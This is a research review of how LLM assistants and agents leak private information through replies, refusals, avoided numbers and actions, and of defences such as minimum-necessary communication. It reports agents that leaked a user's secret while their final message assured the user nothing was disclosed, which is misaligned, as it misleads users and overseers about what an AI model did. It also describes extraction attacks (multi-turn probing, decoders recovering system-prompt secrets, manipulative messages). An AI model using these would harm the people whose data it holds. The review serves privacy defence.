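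These three studies measured direct disclosure, which in the study of computer-use agents included paraphrases. They do not show whether the same instructions would stop an assistant from asking for a low-sodium meal.

### What agents collect before they write

Cues from sensitive records cannot enter a reply if the model never sees those records. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out memories unnecessary for the task before the assistant starts to write. But many agents choose what to look up, and a privacy prompt only partly limits those choices.

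*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents collected, whether or not they later disclosed it. In one of its 1,182 invented tasks, an agent needs two of a patient's laboratory results. It can request just those values or the whole record, which includes the patient's national identity number and home address. Across all tasks, ten agents collected unnecessary sensitive information in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases.

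The researchers then told five of the models never to expose sensitive data without authorisation, and listed the protected categories. GPT-5.1 collected unnecessary data in 11.8% of cases, down from 20.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.5%, down from 48.2%. Across the five models, the relative reduction was between 24% and 43%. The instruction was more about exposing data than collecting it, so telling agents to request only the necessary fields might work better.

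Some of the tasks also involved inference. In one, an agent has to report a shop customer's loyalty points and delivery status, but it can also look up the customer's purchases of prenatal vitamins and maternity clothes. After these tasks, the researchers asked the agents leading questions about the person. On average, the agents stated the sensitive conclusion, such as a likely pregnancy, in 53% of cases. This figure counts what the agents said under questioning, not what an outsider could infer from an ordinary reply.

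### Longer conversations

A privacy prompt that works for one reply also has to work throughout a conversation. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studies this by extending CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark for assistants with long-term memory. CIMemories has 10 invented users, with an average of 147 personal attributes each, and 49 tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord or writing to an employer. GPT-5 labelled which attributes were appropriate to share in each task. The extended version turns the tasks into conversations between two agents. It counts an attribute as fully disclosed only if the agent states every part of it, so attributes that can only be inferred are not counted.

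Without a privacy prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking disclosed about 1.6% of the attributes it should have withheld in one-turn conversations and 4.9% in six-turn ones. With a prompt based on contextual integrity, the figures were 1.9% and 2.8%, so the prompt helped in the longer conversations but not in the shortest ones. It made little difference for the two other models in this comparison. A different prompt, which stressed that the task must succeed, increased disclosure by 39% on average across seven models, even though it also forbade sharing private information.

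Much of the risk may come early in a conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which also measured direct disclosure, reports 311 first-time disclosures of protected values in 970 conversations of up to 20 turns. Of these, 188 occurred between the first and third turns, so testing only one reply would have missed most of them.

Other agents can also weaken the effect of an instruction. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, placed agents on a simulated social network where some posts freely discussed the agents' human users. Telling GPT-5 not to disclose private information cut the number of its posts and replies that disclosed it from 2,296 to 482. The same instruction cut GPT-4o's number only from 2,624 to 2,102. A judging model decided whether each post revealed private information, so these counts again measure direct disclosure.

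*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) measured both direct disclosure and inference. The agent received a patient's records with each attribute labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose, so it didn't have to recognise the sensitive facts for itself. When the other party asked honest questions, the agent usually finished within two to five turns and disclosed nothing inappropriate.

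A persistent attacker did much better. Over as many as 100 turns, it got the agent to state a patient's family medical history in 65% to 75% of conversations, depending on the attacker's strategy. An earlier attack that treated each question separately succeeded in 15%. The attacker succeeded 70% of the time with mental health conditions, for which the researchers also counted correct inferences made with high confidence. Some of those successes may have been direct disclosures. Each rate comes from only 20 patients and an older model, Qwen 2.5. In one conversation, the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression.

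## What avoided words, refusals and actions reveal

An observer may learn something from the fact that an assistant is withholding information. Suppose a colleague asks Maria's assistant why she was away on Monday. The assistant has always answered such questions, saying that she was at a conference or waiting for a plumber. This time it replies that it can't discuss the reason.

Suppose that 10% of absences are medical, and that the assistant declines to explain all of those but only 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 absences, it declines to explain 100 medical ones and 45 others. A refusal therefore raises the probability that an absence is medical from 10% to about 69%. To keep Maria's dialysis secret, the assistant must also decline to explain her other absences, such as when she is waiting for a plumber. If it declined to explain every absence, the probability would stay at 10%.

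### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Governments faced this problem long before language models. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the American office that mediates disputes over public records, describes the best-known case. In 1975 a journalist asked the CIA for records about the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. Agencies normally find such records and withhold them, which confirms that the records exist. But even the project's existence was secret, so the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any records.

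Agencies now also use this "Glomar response" to protect individuals. If the police said they had a file on somebody but would not release it, many people would assume the person had been a suspect.

Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist works only if agencies also do it when they have none. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) gives the hypothetical example of an agency that answers "no records" to nine requests about named people, then refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth. That refusal in effect discloses that a file exists. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, warns public authorities in *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny?* that if they refuse only when they hold the information, this "will become apparent over time".

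One safeguard is for officials to decide whether to refuse before they search, so that the answer cannot depend on what they find. ICO's *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information* allows an authority to neither confirm nor deny without first establishing whether it holds anything, and OGIS notes that American agencies ordinarily don't search before giving this response.

The 1986 American guidance required a search when the aim was to protect someone's privacy, because the records might show something the public ought to know about, such as serious misconduct by a senior official. A refusal under that procedure suggests that any file on the person contains no such finding.

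Uniform refusals also deny people harmless answers. The ICO therefore tells authorities to identify in advance the types of request that need them, rather than use them for everything. A request for all complaints about banks in the past six months would probably get a normal answer, while a request for last month's complaints about one branch might not. Similarly, an assistant could decline to explain any absence but still say when Maria is free.

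### Refusals an outsider could predict

Database researchers have made this idea precise by studying "auditors", programs that refuse a question if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's private value. *Simulatable Auditing*, a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, deals with what the refusals reveal. Shmatikov explains the paper in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides.

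Suppose a database holds one private number for each of three people. A user asks for the sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest number.

- If the largest is 9, the auditor can safely answer, because the user won't know whose number it is.
- The largest cannot be below 5, because three numbers below 5 cannot add up to 15.
- If the largest is exactly 5, all three must be 5. Answering would reveal everybody's number, so the auditor refuses.

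A user who knows how the auditor works can therefore conclude from the refusal that all three numbers are 5, which is what the auditor was trying to hide.

A refusal can also reveal more when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two. It would refuse only if both were close to 0 or both were close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50.

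Kenthapadi and colleagues make the decision to refuse simulatable, which means that somebody who had seen only the questions and the earlier answers could predict it. The auditor decides without using the real numbers. It checks every set of numbers that fits the earlier answers, and refuses if answering would expose anybody in any of them. Once it has given the sum, it always refuses to give the largest number, even when that number is a harmless 9. The user therefore learns nothing from a refusal, but gets fewer answers.

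An assistant should decide whether to refuse, and word its refusals, in the same way whether or not there is something to hide. If it says "I'm afraid I can't discuss that" about a hospital visit and "I don't share her schedule" about a plumber, a regular correspondent could learn to tell sensitive appointments from ordinary ones.

This is hard for language models because the secret is usually in the context window when they decide what to write, so they resemble the auditor that looks at the real numbers. Some refusals also reveal the secret directly by quoting it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which someone tried to extract a protected value from a model. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it.

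### Writing around a secret

Avoiding a secret can change the rest of what a model writes, even if the model never names it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* tested this by giving models a secret word and asking them to write a short story. One instruction told the model not to mention the word or hint at it, and a stronger one told it to avoid any related themes, images or words. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words, was told one of the words, and had to pick the story it belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time.

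When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under the milder instruction, the second model picked the right story 78% of the time, because the stories drifted towards the secret. Under the stronger instruction, the second model was right only 25% of the time. For example, when the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety. This was so far from patience that the other story looked like a better match. An observer who knew that Opus was avoiding the word could reverse every choice and be right 75% of the time. For GPT-5.4, reversing the choices would be right 91% of the time. Only DeepSeek V3.2 stayed close to chance.

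The stronger instruction still made the word much harder to guess. Given up to 20 attempts from a single story, the second model named the word in 2 of 210 cases, compared with 45 of 210 under the milder instruction. The avoidance was also hard to exploit without knowing how the writing model behaved. When the researchers told six guessing models to look for topics that a story conspicuously avoided, only two did better than chance.

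Short jokes did not leak the secret at all, because the models told much the same jokes whatever the secret was. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Text that doesn't vary with a secret cannot reveal it, so the models happened to follow the rule about uniform withholding.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to suppress a concept rarely named it, but their text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text written from prompts that didn't mention it.

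### Recovering a number from harmless answers

A list of random numbers can reveal a secret number that isn't in it. This is more surprising than a story revealing a secret word, because a story gives a model many ways to hint at the word. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested number lists from eight models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

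Each model received a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in its system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as 20 random numbers, a recipe or a quiz. They collected answers for many different secrets and trained a decoder, a small language model, to predict the secret using only the text any user would see. They tested the decoder on answers that weren't in its training data.

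All eight models refused every direct request for the secret, but the decoder recovered every two-digit test secret from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered four-digit secrets in full in 82% of cases on Opus and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. Reaching 82% on Opus required follow-up requests that depended on the digits already guessed. With fixed requests, the rate on Opus was also 44%.

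GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted much better. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither leaked above chance when the secret had four or more digits. But they also report that the decoder found the first digit of eight-digit secrets more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast may not have been completely resistant.

These results are for the request and decoder that worked best on each model. Requests for lists of numbers as long as the secret leaked by far the most, while recipes, quizzes and short creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

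### How suppression gives the number away

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression, in which a model systematically avoids a value it was told to protect. Suppose a model is protecting the number 47, and a user asks it 50 times for 20 random numbers between 00 and 99. If every number were equally likely, each would appear about 10 times among the 1,000, but 47 never appears. The chance that any particular number would be missing by luck is about 1 in 23,000, so the absence of 47 suggests that it is the protected number. A single list would reveal much less, because at least 80 of the 100 numbers are missing from any list of 20.

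The researchers measure this avoidance as:

suppression = 1 − (share of the model's numbers that equal the secret ÷ share expected by chance)

For a two-digit secret, the expected share is 1%. If 47 never appears, suppression is 1. At four appearances in 1,000, suppression is 0.6, and at 10 it is 0. Real language models don't produce all numbers equally often, so some harmless numbers will also be rare. This is one reason to train a decoder on a particular model instead of just looking for gaps.

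The most direct evidence for suppression comes from a test in which researchers put several numbers of the same length in the context window and told the model to protect only one. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance on four of the six models, but never did noticeably better than chance on the others. Opus wrote the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the unprotected ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

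Models that suppressed the secret more also leaked it more. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. The researchers trained decoders on answers given under their standard instruction, then tested them on answers given under other instructions. The table shows how often the decoders identified each digit of a two-digit secret. Random guessing would identify a digit 10% of the time.

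| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64.3% | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Standard instruction | 43.3% | 42.0% | 70.3% |
| "The secret is [number]. Keep it private." | 5.4% | 17.0% | 69.5% |
| Personal memory file marked confidential | 4.5% | 8.3% | 65.6% |

With Opus and GPT-5.4, the more forceful the instruction to protect the number, the easier the number was to recover. The long policy prohibited Opus from transforming the number in any way or confirming guesses about it, yet Opus's answers leaked far more under that policy than under the one-line instruction.

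### How far the number results apply

The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly reflects the difference between models that leaked a lot and models that barely leaked. Among the three models in the leaky group for this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, which means little with so few models. Opus suppressed the secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 versus 0.69) but leaked more.

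Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the number almost completely, however the instruction was worded. The Opus figures come from only ten test secrets. The researchers also didn't retrain the decoder for each instruction, so some of the drop under the one-line version could have occurred because the decoder wasn't trained on that wording. Opus did, however, suppress the number much less under that version.

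The attack also requires the observer to know the secret's length and the developer to have singled out a particular value for protection. Many real secrets don't meet these requirements. As Fairoze and colleagues point out, a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no specific value to avoid. The results therefore don't show that general privacy prompts, such as the one Huang and colleagues tested in *InferPriv*, make secrets easier to infer.

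The observer also has to know which model the assistant uses and pay to train a decoder. For four-digit secrets on Opus, the queries cost about $5,000, but the observer could then use the same decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on that model.

Models probably leak secrets through more than the numbers they avoid. In another test, the researchers gave models a one-digit secret, had them answer 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot, and deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus's secret 61.3% of the time, against 10% by chance. Other decoders picked up differences in length or style. The test had only 80 evaluation cases, but decoders trained on shuffled secrets performed no better than chance, which suggests the effect is real.

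The paper also reports that attackers who wrote their own manipulative messages could extract whole Social Security numbers from simulated personal assistants.

A model could avoid this kind of leakage by writing 47 as often as any other number. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train models to do this when the possible secrets are few and known, but they don't know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language. Output filters that search for the secret can't prevent the leakage, because the secret isn't in the text.

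### Traces of a user's memories

The researchers also looked for traces of personal facts, using one invented user from the CIMemories benchmark. They varied which of 15 memories Opus 4.6 had in its context window while it did ordinary writing tasks. A decoder then predicted from each text whether a particular memory had been in the context window.

The decoder's advantage is the share of memories in the context window that it detected minus the share of absent memories that it wrongly reported. It scored 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked only for memories repeated in the text. In one example, Opus wrote an email explaining changes in the user's productivity. The email never mentioned adoption, but the decoder detected that the context window had included a memory about reading two books on adoption.

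An advantage of 0.319 is modest evidence. The decoder detected about 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent, so a positive result doubles the odds that a memory is present. An observer who had put the chance at 10% would raise it to about 18%. When the researchers adjusted the decoder to match the language model's lower false-alarm rate, it detected 14.0% of the memories, compared with 8.2% for the language model.

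The decoder also could only detect memories specified in advance. All the data came from a single user profile, so the decoder may have learned patterns that don't apply to other users. Still, the result suggests that a memory can influence a text without leaving a cue that a person checking the draft would notice.

### Choices that disclose a secret

An agent's actions can also reveal what it knows. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents two tasks in a row. In one example, an agent first checks the user's role on a trade union's membership list. It then registers the user for a community event on another website, either through the union, through another organisation or without one.

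Every option completes the registration, and the user has told the agent not to share their personal details with any website. In this example, agents that had read the membership list chose the union's option in 90.3% of sessions. The event website's ordinary access log recorded the choice, so the site's operator could infer that the user belonged to the union.

The benchmark has 100 tasks of this kind, covering secrets such as occupation, subscription level and bank. Across six models, agents that had learned a secret chose the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions and the general option in 31.2%. Agents that skipped the first errand, and so had not learned the secret, chose the general option 87.2% of the time.

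Agents chose a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched the secret and in only 1.2% when the secret was something else, so a click is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 51. If a website's operator thought there was a 5% chance that a visitor belonged to the union, an average click on the matching option would raise that estimate to about 73%.

In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its memory that it wouldn't share what it had learned, but in 56.7% of them it still leaked the secret by choosing the matching option. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 noted that it would continue "without sharing this plan info with the new site", then opened the help guide for the user's Plus plan. Agents seem to treat privacy mainly as a matter of what they write.

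Users may not find out that an agent has leaked their information. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which an agent leaked information, its final message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. In one session, Claude opened the guide for the user's Premium plan, then explained that it had used the plan's name only "internally to pick the correct guide to open". An agent's account of what it disclosed is therefore poor evidence, and Shahriar and colleagues recommend checking it against the agent's actions.

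Agents were more careful with some secrets than with others. The researchers compared how often agents picked the same option when they knew the secret and when they didn't. For ten kinds of secret, including occupation, account settings and document ownership, knowing the secret raised the rate by an average of 83.0 percentage points. The increase was 2.6 points for the user's bank and 2.8 for their health provider. In 88.1% of the health-provider sessions, agents entered health information by hand instead of importing it from the provider. Importing records from a clinic obviously reveals which clinic the user attends, while opening a help page may not seem to reveal anything.

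Leakage also depended on what the agent had done earlier. In the 13 scenarios that allowed a comparison, the difference averaged 70.7 points when the first errand required using the secret and 32.0 points when it didn't. Agents were much more likely to write the secret in their memory when the errand required using it. Shahriar and colleagues suggest carrying over only the information the next task needs, although some tasks legitimately depend on earlier ones.

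The test websites were simple and artificial, and the general option was always as quick and cheap as the others. On a real website, the general option might be less useful, and a user who wants help with a Plus plan might prefer the Plus guide even after asking for privacy. The 61.1% is therefore better evidence that agents overlook this kind of disclosure than of how often users would object to it.

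Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents choose a general option whenever it completes the task. To protect the user, an agent would have to do this for harmless facts too. If it named the organisation when registering book club members but left it out for union members, the website's operator could learn to treat the general option as a sign of something sensitive.

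## How much the task itself must reveal

An agent can't always complete a task without revealing something. If Paula needs somewhere to keep her insulin and the hotel supplies refrigerators only on request, the travel coordinator has to learn that she wants one. However the agent words the request, it gives the coordinator more reason to suspect diabetes. Completing the task therefore requires some leakage, and the rest comes from details the coordinator didn't need.

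### A lower limit on leakage

Let X be the protected fact, R the result the recipient must learn, and M the message. If the recipient can work out R from M, the data-processing inequality gives:

I(X;M) ≥ I(X;R)

In words, a message that makes the task succeed carries at least as much information about the secret as the result does. The total divides into two parts:

I(X;M) = I(X;R) + I(X;M | R)

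I(X;R) is the unavoidable leakage. I(X;M | R) is what the message would still reveal to someone who already knew the result, and a better message could avoid this additional leakage.

In the earlier example, mentioning medical supplies raised the coordinator's estimate that the traveller takes insulin from 2% to about 55%, while a plain question about a refrigerator raised it to between 7% and 8%. If a plain request reveals about as much as that question, and no wording reveals less, then the rise to 7% or 8% is unavoidable, but different wording could have prevented the further rise to about 55%.

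When the result has nothing to do with the secret, the limit is zero. Changing the task can also lower it. If the hotel put a refrigerator in every room, Paula's assistant wouldn't have to ask for one.

Even cryptography cannot hide what the result of a task reveals. In secure function evaluation, several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, note that this hides everything except what the parties can deduce from the result, so it offers no real privacy when the result gives the secret away. For example, two people who compute their average salary can each work out what the other earns. *Approximate Privacy* (2009) starts from the observation that perfect privacy, where the parties learn nothing beyond the result, can be impossible or highly impractical, and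 proposes a ratio for how much of it they can keep.

Current models seem to reveal more than the task requires. *SNEAK* (2026) scored messages both for usefulness and for how much they leaked about a secret. Several models wrote very useful messages that leaked a lot, while people wrote useful messages that leaked much less. *Loyal Agents* (2026) found almost no correlation between the usefulness of a reply and its leakage in three trained models. Neither result shows how close anyone came to the least leakage possible, but both suggest that much of the leakage isn't needed to succeed at the task.

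### Why a useful release cannot teach nothing

A stricter aim would be for the observer to learn nothing about the person from a message. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this for statistical databases in 1977: access to the database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that useful databases cannot meet this aim in general.

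Dwork and Naor use an example about height to explain the problem. Suppose a person's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, even if the database contains no information about her.

The proof turns this into a general method. A simplified version with single digits works like this:

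1. A database is about to publish a statistic that nobody can guess in advance. Its last digit will be 4.
2. A patient's secret is the digit 7. Somebody who knows both digits adds them to get 11, and tells an analyst only the last digit of the sum, 1.
3. The 1 is useless by itself, because the secret could still be any digit.
4. When the statistic comes out, the analyst subtracts 4 from 11 and gets 7.

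Dwork and Naor identify the usefulness of the statistic as the obstacle to preventing this. Adding noise doesn't prevent it if the analyst still learns something useful, because the person passing on the hint can use a code that tolerates errors.

They admit that such an attacker is "arguably contrived", and they don't conclude that privacy research is pointless. But their result means that any claim about leakage has to specify what the observer already knows. If someone has told Maria's colleague that she would offer a Tuesday only if she were on dialysis, even "Tuesday at ten works" reveals that she is on dialysis, and no assistant can guard against every such hint.

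Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, uses the example of a smoker called Mary to explain the privacy guarantee a database can offer. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if her data had not been in the study, so the harm comes from the finding, not from her participation. The finding also helps her, because it leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

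Differential privacy therefore limits only the effect of taking part. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's row, and any set S of possible outputs:

P(output in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | D′)

If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's row can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%. This limit works well for statistics about thousands of people, but an assistant writing about Maria has, in effect, a database with one row. Under the same limit, the message could barely depend on what her calendar contained, so a colleague couldn't learn from it when she was free.

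### Whether an inference can be a breach

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, published in June 2021 by ten researchers including Dwork and Naor, draws a broader lesson from the smoking example. It responded to a paper which had found that the US Census Bureau's new privacy protections did not make predictions of voters' ethnicity from names and addresses any less accurate. The ten researchers replied that such a prediction applies a general pattern to a person and exposes nobody's census response. Similarly, someone who learns that a Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk of cancer is higher, and in their view this inference doesn't violate his privacy.

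*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes a related objection to measuring privacy loss by comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a release. By that measure, publishing the fact that smoking causes cancer would count as a privacy violation. The same objection could apply to measuring leakage from an assistant's message as a change in belief.

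The smoking argument shows that the medical study did not wrong Mr S, but it doesn't show the same for whoever told the insurer that he smokes. To draw a conclusion about a particular person, an observer needs both a general pattern and a fact about that person. Maria's colleague learned the pattern from his father's illness, and nobody wronged Maria by teaching it to him. Her assistant supplied the fact about her. The colleague already knew the pattern before he read the message, so the change in his belief measures what that fact contributed.

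A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that it is appropriate to share Maria's working hours with a colleague, so whatever he infers from them must be appropriate too. Contextual integrity does not handle this case easily. According to *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), a major limitation of the theory is that it covers meaningful facts, such as a person's age, but not what others infer from a photograph. The paper adds that a theory based on norms cannot condemn a harmful practice once it has become normal.

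Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, accept that appropriate flows of information can lead to inappropriate ones through inference. But they reject the idea that AI can infer "everything from everything", because it would make protecting any type of data pointless. They argue that many striking results, such as a model that predicted political orientation from face shape with 72% accuracy, lack a sound reason why the data should reveal the trait. Dialysis timetables are a stronger case, because the way clinics schedule treatment explains the connection between the data and the trait.

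Where an inference does work, they propose regulating not just the type of data but also who receives it, how recipients may use it and on what conditions. American health privacy law already does this. They argue that reclassifying a harmless type of data as private would be only a stopgap, because AI will keep finding new ways to infer the same thing.

Such rules can restrain an organisation. For example, an employer could forbid managers from using calendar data to assess anyone's health. But no rule can stop a colleague from recognising a timetable, so Maria's protection from him depends mostly on what her assistant sends.

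### Counting the bits in a calendar

A message that picks out one of N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits of information. For a working week of 40 one-hour slots, the limits are:

| Reply | Number of possible replies | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one proposed slot is free | 2 | 1 bit |
| One free slot | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| Three free slots | 9,880 | 13.3 bits |
| The full free/busy grid | About 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |

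Real calendars contain less information than the 40-bit maximum, because meetings cluster and most people keep lunch free. Still, a single slot reveals only 5.3 bits, which leaves out much of the calendar.

A small message can still give away a whole secret, because the answer to a yes-or-no question is at most one bit. How much the message reveals depends on how strongly the secret affects the choice of slot. Suppose the working day runs from nine to five, and Maria's only commitments are dialysis from nine to one on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, which takes up 12 of her 40 one-hour slots. Everyone else also has 12 busy slots, but at random times. Before the reply, the colleague puts the chance that Maria has dialysis on those mornings at 0.1%.

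If the assistant picks one of the free slots at random, the chance of "Tuesday at ten" is 1 in 28 for somebody with Maria's timetable and 1 in 40 for anybody else. The likelihood ratio is 1.43, which raises the colleague's estimate to 0.14%. The entire rise comes from learning that Tuesday at ten is free, which is certain for somebody with her timetable and 70% likely for anybody else. This leakage is unavoidable because the colleague has to know the slot is free to meet her then.

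Now suppose the assistant always offers the earliest free slot, and the colleague knows this. The assistant offers only Monday at one, Maria's earliest, but the colleague can infer from the rule that she is busy all Monday morning. Only 0.42% of other people would have the same earliest slot, so the likelihood ratio is about 237 and the colleague's estimate rises to 19%. In a real office, more people may have meetings on Monday morning. If 5% of other people were first free on Monday at one, the estimate would rise only to about 2%.

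Researchers who design scheduling software have long accepted that the result itself reveals some information. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) classes the agreed meeting time as "semi-private information", which participants learn from the meeting itself. Its software hid the list of participants until they met. A version that hid more about how the participants' problems were connected timed out on smaller problems.

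### Choosing the least revealing message

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), a method for choosing what one agent sends to another. It has five steps:

1. The application's developer writes a contract. It sets out the purpose of the message, the recipient, the fields it may contain, how long it remains valid, where it may go next and whether agents may store it.
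2. The application generates a short list of candidate messages, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary, one feasible time, or a "receipt" that confirms a result without giving reasons.
3. A validator discards any candidate that breaks the contract or would leave the recipient unable to do the task.
4. The software chooses the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk, using fixed rules or a trained estimator.
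5. A monitor checks every later attempt to forward, log, store or retrieve the message. If an agent writes something new based on the message, the new text can have tighter limits but not looser ones.

For Maria's meeting, the contract might let a coordinating agent receive one slot, for one turn of the conversation, and forbid the agent to forward or store it. A list of all her busy hours would break the contract, and "Maria is busy this week" would fail the sufficiency test. "Tuesday at ten" passes both and is an example of minimal disclosure, the least revealing available message that still lets the recipient do the task.

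If no candidate passes, the system can refuse, ask the user, or hand the private calculation to a trusted broker, a separate component that reads the private data and returns only an authorised result.

Xu and colleagues measure leakage as:

excess attacker accuracy = accuracy with the public result and the internal records − accuracy with the public result alone

An excess of 0.30 would mean that an attacker who also reads the agents' messages, logs and memory guesses the secret correctly in 30 more cases out of every 100 than one who sees only the public result. The excess is therefore a rough test of avoidable leakage, but it would miss the leak from always offering the earliest slot, because the slot is part of the public result and the measure subtracts what that result reveals.

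### The main test

The researchers tested MNC on MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private information must cooperate. They ran 200 scenarios on each of three small models, for a total of 600 runs, or trajectories, per method. The agents used tools, stored memories and revised their plans after each message, so a withheld detail could affect later steps.

Five attackers then tried to infer the protected information. One used word counts, one overall meaning, one statistical likelihood, one a few worked examples, and one how the system had behaved, such as whether it had refused or used the broker. The table gives the excess for whichever attacker did best.

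| Method | Tasks completed | Excess attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share freely | 37.3% | 0.326 |
| Monitor alone | 40.2% | 0.246 |
| Rewriting the message, with no limits on later use | 32.5% | 0.063 |
| Receipts only | 52.8% | 0.035 |
| MNC | 56.7% | 0.035 |
| MNC with a leakage budget | 47.3% | 0.026 |
| MNC with a leakage budget and a broker | 37.8% | 0.017 |

MNC removed about nine-tenths of the excess, and the agents also completed more tasks. Perhaps these small models worked better with short messages in a fixed form than with long explanations. Receipts-only agents also did much better than agents that shared freely, which supports this explanation.

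Receipts alone gave the same excess as MNC, so most of the privacy gain at the first step comes from sending a short message of a fixed kind, and the limits on later use matter after that. In a separate test, the researchers kept the text the same and tried to forward it, log it externally, store it permanently or retrieve it after it had expired. These forbidden uses succeeded 99.9% of the time when the message was only rewritten and 0.4% of the time with MNC, which still delivered 99.6% of legitimate messages.

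Rewriting could not pass this test, because it cannot stop anyone from forwarding a message. The monitor alone blocked almost as much as MNC, allowing only 0.8% of forbidden uses, but it did little to make the messages less revealing. MNC combines the two, but neither part can control what happens once a message reaches a person or an outside service that the monitor doesn't cover.

Another test compared MNC with redaction and fact-level access control, which limits the facts each agent may see. The tasks concerned purchasing, hospital referrals and staffing, and an attacker could combine separate facts to infer a private one. When agents shared freely, their internal messages raised the accuracy of three attacking models by 0.327, 0.542 and 0.673. Redaction and access control reduced these gains but did not eliminate them, because agents could still pass on derived facts correlated with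 the hidden ones. MNC's receipts gave none of the three models a measurable gain.

### Setting a leakage budget

A leakage budget is a cap on the total inferential leakage allowed over a series of messages. In MNC, each message uses up as much of the budget as it adds to the estimated risk of everything sent so far. The researchers tried five budgets:

| Budget | Tasks completed | Excess attacker accuracy | Runs in which the system refused |
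|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 0.012 | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 0.021 | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.035 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 0.048 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 0.062 | 4.7% |

The agents completed more tasks as the leakage budget rose to 1.0. Doubling it to 2.0 increased leakage without improving the work, so the extra disclosure was avoidable. Xu and colleagues chose 0.5 as the best compromise. The budgeted version completed fewer tasks in the main test than it did here at 0.5, so the comparison between budgets is more useful than the exact figures.

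### When the recipient needs private evidence

A receipt doesn't help a recipient who needs some of the private evidence. Other systems have had this problem too. El Yagoubi and colleagues designed 50 scenarios to study the trade-off between privacy and completing the task. Agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks when strict settings stopped them from sharing any sensitive data.

Xu and colleagues tested 400 "entangled" cases, in which the task requires evidence derived from private data and a receipt isn't always enough:

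| Method | Tasks completed | Cases that exposed forbidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share freely | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| Rewriting the message | 74.5% | 19.4% |
| Receipts only | 69.2% | 12.6% |
| MNC | 68.4% | 4.2% |
| MNC with a leakage budget and a broker | 80.4% | 1.6% |

MNC alone greatly reduced exposure, but agents completed slightly more than a fifth fewer tasks than when they shared freely. It refused in 22.8% of cases. Adding the broker recovered most of the lost tasks, and the system used the broker in 41.6% of cases.

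The 1.6% includes only information that the recipient wasn't supposed to receive. It excludes the unavoidable inferences the recipient could draw from evidence the task required. The user also has to trust the broker with the private data.

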